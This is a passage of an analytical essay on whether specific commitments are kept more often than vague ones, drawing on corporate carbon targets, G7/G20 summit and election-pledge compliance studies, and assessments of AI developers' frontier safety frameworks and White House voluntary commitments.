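In 2016 Ioannou, Li and Serafeim found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. The link was weaker where companies paid staff for meeting the targets. Difficult targets may have led companies to try harder, as goal-setting theory predicts, or the companies that set them may already have had good plans for reaching them.

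According to *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025), a 2019 study of 1,335 companies found that emissions fell more at companies with larger planned cuts, longer time frames and absolute targets, which limit total emissions rather than emissions per unit of something, such as sales. Simply having a target made no significant difference, but about 95% of the study's observations came from companies with a target, so there were few observations from companies without one for comparison.

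A company can meet an intensity target and still emit more. If it cuts emissions per dollar of sales by 20% while its sales grow by 50%, its total emissions rise by 20%. An intensity target can be as specific as a target for total emissions, so specificity alone doesn't show whether meeting a target will reduce total emissions.

*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* gives another reason to be cautious about completion rates. Some companies choose targets they can meet within a year, while others set distant targets they never intend to meet. The first group will look reliable, but the second group's missed targets won't show up in completion rates for decades.

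Companies can also make a target easier to meet by choosing a favorable base year, the year from which they measure the cut. Kacperczyk found that emissions are typically highest in the chosen base year. Suppose a company normally emits 100 units a year but emitted 120 in one year. If it uses that year as its base and promises a 15% cut, its limit is 102, so it can meet the target by returning to its normal emissions.

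Kacperczyk found that about 72% of companies were behind their pledged emissions path over the past decade. On average, their yearly rate of reduction was 5.8 percentage points below what the pledge required. Companies with fast-growing sales or large supply-chain emissions were furthest behind, and those with longer pledges had smaller shortfalls. But longer pledges usually require smaller cuts each year, so a smaller shortfall doesn't necessarily mean more effort. A company that is behind could also still meet its pledge, since it might plan to make its largest cuts late.

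### Targets that disappeared

Once a target's deadline passes, it should be clear whether the company met the target. In the working paper *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, which led to a 2025 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Lu, Kim and Jiang tracked 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

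| Outcome | Companies | Share of all 1,041 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Finnair was one of the companies whose target disappeared, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2017 the airline promised to lower its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't mention that target but included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

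Among the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88% had met their target. That figure is too high, because companies with bad results had more reason not to report them. The researchers could work out what had happened at 117 of the 320 companies that didn't report an outcome. All 117 had absolute targets, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same were true of all 320, the success rate across all 1,041 companies would fall to 72%. The pandemic also lowered many companies' emissions in 2020, so some may have met absolute targets without trying.

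Companies quietly dropped these targets even though they included a number and a date, but those details allowed researchers to notice. Nobody could have compiled a list of companies that quietly abandoned a promise to "take climate change seriously", so a comparison of specific and vague pledges would find disappearances only among the specific ones.

The missed targets drew little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets, and only 26 acknowledged the shortfall. None of the 88 issued a press release about it, and the media covered only three of the misses. The published version (Lu et al., 2025) found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or shareholder proposals on the environment. Announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and environmental scores.

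Evidence on penalties is mixed. Kacperczyk's lecture suggested that investors punish companies that fail to meet their pledges. But *Behind Schedule*, which also gives the 72% figure, describes the first generation of pledges as having no effect on companies' market value. It predicts that a second generation will tie emissions cuts to money, such as executives' pay or the cost of a company's financing.

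The accountability argument fails at its second step here. The targets were specific enough for anyone to identify a breach, but almost nobody checked, and those who did had no way to penalize the companies.

### Did the pledges cause the cuts?

Companies that make climate pledges often cut emissions afterwards. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find pledges in news articles about US companies and found that the companies later reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) found that companies with commitments went on to reduce their emissions "further", which suggests that some were already cutting them, as one would expect if companies promise what they already plan to do.

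The studies disagree about which companies pledge. Bauer and colleagues found that pledging companies were larger and more polluting than the rest, while Kacperczyk reported that low emitters were far more likely to pledge. This may be because Bauer and colleagues took pledges from newspapers, which write mostly about large companies, whereas Kacperczyk used targets that companies around the world had registered with CDP or the Science Based Targets initiative. Either way, companies that pledge already differ from those that don't before the pledge can have any effect.

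Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, tried to separate the effect of a pledge from differences between the companies that make pledges and those that don't. They studied promises to reach net zero, usually by mid-century, using a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if emissions fall by 8% at companies that adopt a target and by 6% over the same years at similar companies that don't, the target's estimated effect is a cut of two percentage points. This estimate is valid only if emissions in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. A company that adopts a target because it has just decided to close a coal plant would break that assumption and make the target look more effective than it was.

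The LSE's summary of the research, *Corporate net zero targets*, reports little evidence that adopting a target led to large or immediate emissions cuts. The estimates are consistent with gradual reductions, and some of the more demanding management practices improved around the time companies adopted targets.

A net-zero target is also less specific than it sounds. It sets a date and a number, but a company can meet it by cutting its own emissions or by paying others to remove or avoid them. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) warns that a lack of clarity on this point blurs the difference between the two. A weak result for net-zero targets therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect from a more specific promise, such as a stated cut at stated sites within five years.

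The climate studies offer better evidence that formal targets and unscripted talk predict emissions cuts than that specific wording does. An investor would learn more from the size of a target and whether the company was already cutting emissions than from its cheap-talk score. The difference-in-differences research tests whether having a target affects emissions, not whether precise wording does. Testing the effect of wording would require comparing companies with the same plans, some of which stated them as a number and a date while others kept them vague. None of these studies includes such a comparison.

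## Do governments and parties keep specific promises more often?

The climate studies mostly compare companies, each of which makes many promises. A more direct test is to compare individual promises, some precise and some vague, and check which were kept. Political scientists have done this for decades with the promises governments make at summits and parties make before elections.

### How researchers score a summit promise

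The leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies plus the European Union, meet every year. The group was called the G8 when Russia was a member. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Since 1996, research groups at the University of Toronto have published reports on whether G7 members keep their summit commitments, and they have done the same for the G20 since 2008. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) contains the rules for judging compliance.

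Researchers first identify the commitments in the leaders' published statements. A statement counts only if it commits the members themselves to future action and is precise enough to measure. "Peace" or "prosperity" alone is usually too general, but "growth" qualifies because it has a standard measure, gross domestic product. Summits produce too many commitments to check them all, so the researchers choose a few that reflect the summit's priorities. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the summit's 148 commitments.

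For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance. The researchers convert an average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so the Kananaskis average of +0.61 becomes 80%.

A member gets −1 if analysts search everywhere and find no evidence either way. It gets +1 if it had taken the promised action before the summit and doesn't reverse it, so a high score doesn't show that the summit changed anything.

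Long deadlines cause another problem, because the researchers usually score only the first year. If members promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, analysts following one passage in the manual would expect $20 billion in the first year. A government that planned to pay near the deadline could score badly and still keep its promise. Another passage contains a warning against dividing financial pledges so evenly.

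### Deadlines, targets and named agencies

The Toronto researchers use the term "compliance catalyst" for wording that guides how members should carry out a commitment, such as a deadline, a numerical target or the name of a responsible agency. They mark each catalyst as present or absent, then test whether commitments that contain it score higher.

In *Making G8 leaders deliver*, Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007) examined compliance with 30 health commitments that G8 leaders made between 1996 and 2005. On a compliance scale from −1 to +1, commitments with a deadline of a year or less scored 0.65 higher (p = 0.03), and those that gave part of the job to the World Health Organization (WHO) scored 0.55 higher (p = 0.06). They advised leaders to set one-year deadlines and seek the WHO's support.

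These estimates depend on very few promises. Only four of the 30 had a one-year deadline. Based on the paper's scores, those four averaged +0.77 and the other 26 averaged +0.41, a gap little more than half the size of the regression estimate. Only two promises named the WHO, and they scored +1.00 and +0.11. When Kirton and colleagues adjusted the scores for members' overall compliance that year, neither effect was significant.

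Later tests used more commitments. Bracht and Nguyen (2018) analysed 477 from the G7 and G8 in *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* and 151 from the G20 in *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts*. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* used 5,407 scores of individual members on 277 commitments from 2008 to 2018. Rapson and Kirton (2024) reported in *AI for Global Governance* that they had extended the G20 data to 7,940 scores.

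| Test | Deadline | Numerical target or sum of money | Named agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton and colleagues, G8 health | One year or less: higher compliance | No effect reported | WHO: higher |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G7 and G8 | Over a year: slightly higher in one version, not significant in another | Target: not significant | Mixed |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G20 | One year or less: not significant; over a year: lower | Target: not significant | Lower |
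| Kirton and Rapson, G20 | Specific date: 15% lower | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rapson and Kirton, G20 | Specific date: 40% lower | Money: 55% lower | No effect reported |

Rapson and Kirton describe their percentages as changes in the probability of compliance, but they are probably changes in the odds. One of their G7 figures is +166%, which is impossible for a probability when members already keep 62% of G7 commitments in full. If they are changes in the odds, a G20 promise with the average 54% chance of being kept in full would have about a 41% chance if it mentioned a date and about a 35% chance if it mentioned money.

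The evidence that commitments with dates have lower compliance is weaker than the number of scores suggests. All the members at a summit sign the same text, so the 5,407 scores cover only 277 different wordings. The paper mentions no adjustment for this. The two G20 tests by Kirton and Rapson also share much of their data, and each explains only about 7% to 8% of the variation in compliance. For G7 climate commitments, *G7 France* (2026) reports almost no difference, with 76% compliance for commitments with deadlines and 74% for all 103 assessed.

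Dated promises might score lower because, as Kirton and Rapson say, a date makes compliance more difficult. They might also score lower because a breach is easier to spot, as with other precise promises. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they have no measure of compliance apart from the scores.

### Firm wording has a better record

Kirton and Rapson also sorted commitments by how firmly they bound the members. "Pledge" and "promise" counted as firm, while "support" and "should" counted as weak. Firm commitments had 12% higher compliance, and in the later test their odds of compliance were 37% higher. The researchers thought firm language might create a shared sense of urgency, though they warned against assuming that it caused the difference. Governments may also use their firmest language for what they already intend to do.

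In March 2026 John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, added a similar comparison to the Global Governance Program manual. Commitments counted as highly ambitious if their verbs promised more than members were already doing. Highly ambitious commitments from the 2025 summit averaged 78% in the interim scores, compared with 35% for less ambitious ones.

Most of that gap comes from the method. Kirton halved the scores of the less ambitious commitments as a penalty. Without this penalty, they averaged about 70%, and the gap was about eight points. Using the 70% figure, the average for all 20 commitments is 75%, which matches the published interim result. At the 1996 summit, where the manual describes no halving, the averages were 78% and 60%, but only 21 commitments had scores.

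*Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* (Burton, 2016) found the opposite in 108 commitments from six summits. More ambitious commitments had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.78. But Burton's scale ranked a commitment higher if it named both an action and its intended result, so it partly measured specificity. Kirton's comparison is closer to measuring strength. In the Toronto evidence, firm wording tends to go with better compliance, while added detail goes with worse compliance or makes little difference.

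### Summit promises about AI

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 127 G7 commitments on AI since 2018, including some on quantum computing. Researchers had scored four of them for compliance, and these averaged 92%, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects.

The wording of these promises made high compliance scores easy to get. In 2019 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and compliance was 100%. In 2024 they promised to work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work", and the G7 Research Group scored compliance at 94% in its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025).

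G20 leaders promised in 2023 to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks. For full marks, a member had to act both to promote cooperation and to further the discussions, but publicly reaffirming the commitment could count towards cooperation. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility that had a panel on AI. It also included a United Nations resolution, which nearly any country could have cited because the General Assembly adopted it by consensus.

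Leaders have made at least one precise promise about AI, with an actor, an act and a date, and governments kept it. At Kananaskis, leaders told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and the ministers produced it at a meeting on 30 and 31 October. This promise isn't among the 20 Kananaskis commitments that researchers scored, so it doesn't count toward the average.

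A commitment to "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature" scored 100%. A promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, including a set of minimum criteria, scored 31%, the lowest of the 20 commitments assessed. Almost any conservation programme would satisfy the biodiversity promise, but only a roadmap would satisfy the minerals one, so the scores don't show that governments cared more about nature than about minerals.

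### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) challenges many voters’ belief that politicians break their promises, using over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected representatives try to keep their election promises.

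Most parties that entered government fulfilled a high share of their pledges, while opposition parties fulfilled substantially fewer. Parties that governed alone fulfilled the most, even without a legislative majority. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party that made it also led the government or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. *Party Mandates and Democracy* (Naurin, Royed and Thomson) reports that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time.

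The researchers excluded vague promises, so these results don't show how often parties keep them. In the manuscript of their article, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) define a pledge as a commitment to carry out a policy or achieve an outcome, specific enough for researchers to test whether the party fulfilled it. This definition includes "We will hire 5,000 nurses" but not "we will stand up for patients."

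If a party's manifesto contains 100 promises, 40 of them detailed enough to test, and the party keeps 30 of those 40, its fulfilment rate is 75%. The other 60 promises don't affect the rate, whether the party acted on all of them or none. A high rate shows that parties often keep testable promises, but not that they keep them more often than vague ones.

Voters and researchers define promises differently. *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?* (2021) reports three experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark. People counted a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. Some of the distrust that surveys record may therefore be about statements that researchers never scored.

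Even the strict definition leaves room for judgement. *Narrow but underdetermined* uses examples from a real coding project to point out that coders can weigh parts of a statement differently, and that a word can mean different things to different audiences. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about which promises belong in the sample and which ones a party kept.

The Toronto researchers also exclude vague statements, but less strictly, since they included the promise to "further discussions" on AI. Their tests of deadlines and targets therefore compare more and less detailed promises only among those they had already judged measurable. Researchers could make the same comparison for election pledges by using software that grades manifesto sentences by specificity to rank the testable pledges, then checking whether parties kept the most detailed ones more often. Thomson and colleagues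 compared different kinds of pledge, such as tax cuts and expanded programmes, but their hypotheses were about how parties share power.

### From governments to companies

Anyone scoring AI developers would face the same choice between counting vague promises generously and leaving them out. To compare vague and specific promises fairly, they would need to set a rule for judging the vague ones before looking at the companies' conduct.

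The negative results for dates are less likely to apply to AI companies. G20 members negotiate their statements together, so a government can end up with a deadline it would not have chosen. A company that writes its own safety framework can pick a date it expects to meet, so companies should keep dated promises more often than G20 members do.

Companies also face fewer of the obstacles that stop parties from keeping their pledges. A chief executive doesn't need a coalition partner's votes, so a company is more like a party that governs alone. But voters can remove a party that breaks its pledges, and a company's customers may not notice or care when it does the same.

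Summit statements and manifestos also stay unchanged after publication, so researchers can score compliance years later against the original wording. Developers revise their safety frameworks, so scorers would have to decide whether dropping a promise before it comes due counts as breaking it.

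## How specific are AI developers' commitments?

Researchers who score summit promises leave out statements they consider too vague to check. Those who study AI developers' safety frameworks have instead mostly read each document in full and marked it down for anything vague or missing. The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. It scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit.

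### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI compares each framework with 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

- identifying risks;
- analysing them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- reducing them;
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them.

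A framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

For security measures, a company gets 60% of the marks for defining its measures precisely and 40% for showing that they are good enough. Amazon named the encryption standards it uses and scored 90% on the first part. It scored 50% on the second, so its total was 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, the highest of the twelve companies. Security measures carry about 4% of the overall weight, so this added only about three points to Amazon's overall score.

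One researcher drafted the scores for three of the groups, and another drafted those for governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent with each other, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would give the same scores. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

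### The twelve scores, and which are out of date

The scores apply only to the versions that SaferAI read. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and shows which companies have since issued a new version.

| AI developer | Overall score | Newer version since the one scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes, version 3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | No, but OpenAI has added a second framework |
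| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | Yes, version 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes, version 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes, a 2026 version |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes, the latest from June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No |
| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | Yes, version 2.0 |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

Six of the twelve scores therefore describe texts that the companies have replaced. Meta's score may now be too low, because Zhu found 57 new commitments in Meta's revised text. Anthropic's may be too high, because Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments in version 3 and strengthened only four. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

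The median score is 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion, such as Anthropic's testing schedule, Amazon's security measures and G42's risk committee. No real company comes close to that score. G42's third place should be read with some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses.

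### Missing numbers and discretionary wording

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million in economic damage in a year. In principle, an outsider could compare a company's decisions with such a statement. None of the twelve companies published a tolerance with both a severity and a probability, and all scored below 25% on setting one.

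Some developers only partly specified how much risk they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI specified more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage for deliberate misuse, but gave no such figures for loss of control over its models. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

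The thresholds that trigger extra safeguards are similarly loose. Eight companies scored 10% or less for expressing them in numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning meaningfully more help than someone could get elsewhere. OpenAI came closer to a numerical definition with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

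Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, without specifying them.

Several companies made their commitments depend on what their competitors did. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so whether a model crossed it could depend on what other companies had released. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor developed equally dangerous models without comparable protection. These conditions are fairly clear, but readers can't tell from the documents alone whether they have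 been met.

### Is this a measure of specificity?

Stelling and colleagues caution that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good it is. A company could still score well with danger thresholds set too high to catch anything or with unqualified auditors. They also take each document at face value, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot.

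There is some reason to treat SaferAI's score as a measure of specificity. Its scale rewards detail on every criterion, and its ranking differs from broader ones as we would then expect. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades companies on many safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Meta making more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind wording its commitments to leave itself more discretion.

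But much of the score depends on what a framework covers. Under SaferAI's published weights, the five criteria that require numbers account for about 9% of the total, and the three that require precise definitions account for another 8%. Many of the others concern whether the company has a particular body or process, such as a board risk committee or an internal audit team, so a company can lose marks on them even if everything it has written is specific.

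Naver committed to testing its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and scored 90% for its testing schedule. That criterion counts for just over 1% of the total, so this precise promise added little to Naver's overall score of 10%. Meta scored zero for its testing schedule and 21% overall.

Zhu's data also suggest that the score partly reflects how many commitments a framework contains. Zhu used a language model to find and code the commitments, then checked many of the results by hand. Zhu's count includes six of the frameworks that SaferAI scored, apparently in the same versions. Of the six, Anthropic's had the most commitments (69) and the highest score, and Naver's had the fewest (17) and the lowest score. The other four had between 39 and 49 commitments and scored between 16% and 21%. Six frameworks are too few to establish a pattern, and Zhu had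 only an English summary of the first version of Naver's framework.

The score also mixes specificity with strength, because discretionary wording loses marks however detailed it is. Even so, it doesn't always separate firm promises from hedged ones. On the criterion for halting development, xAI and OpenAI both scored 50%, although xAI described only what it "may" do and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest threshold. OpenAI lost marks because it had not promised to withdraw models already in use.

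The overall score is best understood as a measure of how closely a framework matches an ideal one. Results on individual criteria, especially numerical thresholds, testing schedules and named decision-makers, are more useful for judging specificity.

### What does a framework demand?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) coded individual provisions of the version OpenAI published in April 2025. Their method comes from affordance theory, the study of what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. A football, for example, makes a game possible only for people who know how to play and want to.

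The researchers sorted provisions by how strongly each one pushes someone towards or away from an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest codes, because the person can't work around them. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker, and "allow" is neutral. The researchers applied the codes to the three decision-makers in OpenAI's framework: the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

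| Provision | Code |
|---|---|
| The chief executive can reject the advisory group's safety recommendations | Allows rejection |
| OpenAI drops the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had played no part in its decisions | Encourages the release of "medium" models |
| The board may reverse a decision | Requests intervention when needed |
| The advisory group can't block a decision by staying out of it | Refuses blocking |

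The paper also compared the framework with a list of 24 types of AI risk from academic research. The framework calls for some evaluation of three types and some research on another three, and allows OpenAI to evaluate the other 18. It does not require OpenAI to evaluate any of the 24.

Coggins and colleagues give two reasons for that last finding. One is that, under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides how much money and staff the evaluations get, and can make decisions without the group. Another company could avoid this weakness in the framework by giving an independent body a veto.

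The other reason is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". On that reasoning, no published document could count as a demand. A company could write that its chief executive must cancel a release whenever an outside auditor objects, and the code would still be "request", because a PDF can't force the chief executive to comply. If every framework gets the same result, the code is no use for comparing them.

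The researchers don't apply this reasoning consistently. The rule against blocking is in the same PDF, but they code it as "refuses", which they rank as highly as "demands". They could reply that the advisory group has only the powers OpenAI gives it, so a sentence is enough to deny it a power, while the chief executive can ignore a sentence. But then the difference comes from who holds power at OpenAI, and the wording matters less than the codes imply.

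The "encourages" code for "medium" models is also doubtful. OpenAI said it removed the label because the label had not affected decisions. Removing it leaves the company free to release such models, which seems closer to "allows".

Even with perfect coding, the method would measure the strength of a commitment rather than its specificity. The rule that the chief executive can reject a recommendation is specific about who may do what, yet it gets the weakest code. "All staff must act responsibly" sounds like a demand but specifies very little.

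Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the "high" danger level, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague", because safeguards should sufficiently reduce the risk at any level of danger.

The critic raises a similar problem with the "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It isn't clear whether this means helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a test found that one novice in a thousand could succeed with the model's help, two careful evaluators could accept that result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

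### Expert grades and lists of common elements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence collected up to 3 June, so the grades reflect more recent documents than SaferAI's study does. For safety frameworks, the panel used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence but assigned its own grades without using fixed weights.

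The panel gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, except that it put Meta above Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the panel relied partly on SaferAI's work.

The grades are an even less direct measure of specificity. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, but each got a D−, just below xAI, which had one. Reviewers gave the two companies some credit for having safety teams. The panel's written comments are more useful for judging specificity. Reviewers found that companies rarely express thresholds in numbers, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also noted that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because the company had not defined who makes decisions.

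Other comparisons describe the frameworks without grading them. Stelling and colleagues list three, by the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), the industry body Frontier Model Forum and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the timing of evaluations, internal and external oversight, and plans for updating the policy. It also notes that some policies differ substantially, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, which emphasise risks in particular fields of use.

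The same element can be much vaguer in some frameworks than in others. METR describes the timing element as concrete timelines for when and how often companies must run evaluations, for example before a model's release. Yet SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies a score of 10% or less for the frequency of their testing. Both findings can be right, because a company that promises only to test before release could go a year afterward without testing the model again and still keep its promise.

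### OpenAI's second framework

SaferAI's 33% score for OpenAI covers only the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It still uses the Preparedness Framework as well.

The new document contains some of the precise duties that SaferAI looked for. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and publish a list of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The 12-month and 30-day intervals match those in SB 53, so the law is the most likely source of this precision.

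The definition of severe harm is also numerical, with a much lower threshold than in the older framework. It includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But it hasn't defined those levels, and it still doesn't publish the probability of severe harm it would accept.

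The wording is looser where OpenAI had more freedom to choose it. OpenAI says it "may" ask outside experts for advice, and it relies partly on "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself, and it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the older framework's wording about novices, so the critic's question about how many novices also applies here.

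Many of the other sentences describe what OpenAI already does, such as maintaining a plan for responding to safety incidents. Zhu counts these as the firmest kind of commitment, reasoning that the present tense in a policy describes a standing practice. A stricter reader could treat them as descriptions of current practices that OpenAI might later change. Two researchers could therefore disagree a good deal about how many commitments the document contains before scoring any of them.

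### The case for flexible wording

AI developers have a serious argument for leaving some of their commitments open. Their frameworks deal with abilities that models don't yet have, and nobody knows which safeguards will work against them, so a detailed safeguard chosen early could easily be the wrong one. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may suit a framework whose main purpose is to help a company learn. They also cite Holden Karnofsky's argument, in defence of the third version of Anthropic's policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

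The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. But if companies loosen their commitments whenever a rival does, they can all end up lowering their standards in turn. OpenAI tried to limit this in its 2025 framework, which requires it to publicly announce any reduction in safeguards it makes because of a competitor and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

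If technical uncertainty explained the vagueness, commitments would be most precise where the methods are well established. SaferAI's results partly fit this. The best score on security measures, where teams can draw on decades of practice in protecting computer systems, was 74%, compared with 40% on safeguards against misuse. The median score on preventing a loss of control, where the science is least settled, was 6%.

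Uncertainty about AI can excuse an imprecise danger threshold much more easily than it can excuse vague governance commitments. A company doesn't need to predict what its next model can do to name the people who may stop its release, and banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Governance had the highest peer ceiling of the four groups, at 75%, but the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

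Other companies did write precise rules on governance. G42 promised a yearly external audit of its compliance and named the members of its risk committee by job title. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This might mean that precise commitments are practical and the leading developers have chosen not to make them. Stelling and colleagues also suggest an alternative, that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to act on them.

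## Have AI developers kept their commitments?

Few researchers have checked systematically whether AI developers keep their commitments. In the broadest attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had carried out the eight commitments first made to the White House in 2023. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

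### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. They divided the commitment on societal risks into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores each. They used only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside tests didn't count. A company got 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

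The scores therefore measure recorded compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company can score zero either because it did not act or because it did not disclose what it did.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If they had awarded points at random, at the study's average rate, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team discussed and settled the 117 scores on which they disagreed. These averaged about seven per company, worth up to 24 percentage points of its total, so small gaps between companies mean little. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

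The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract of the version published in October 2025.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got full marks |
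| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
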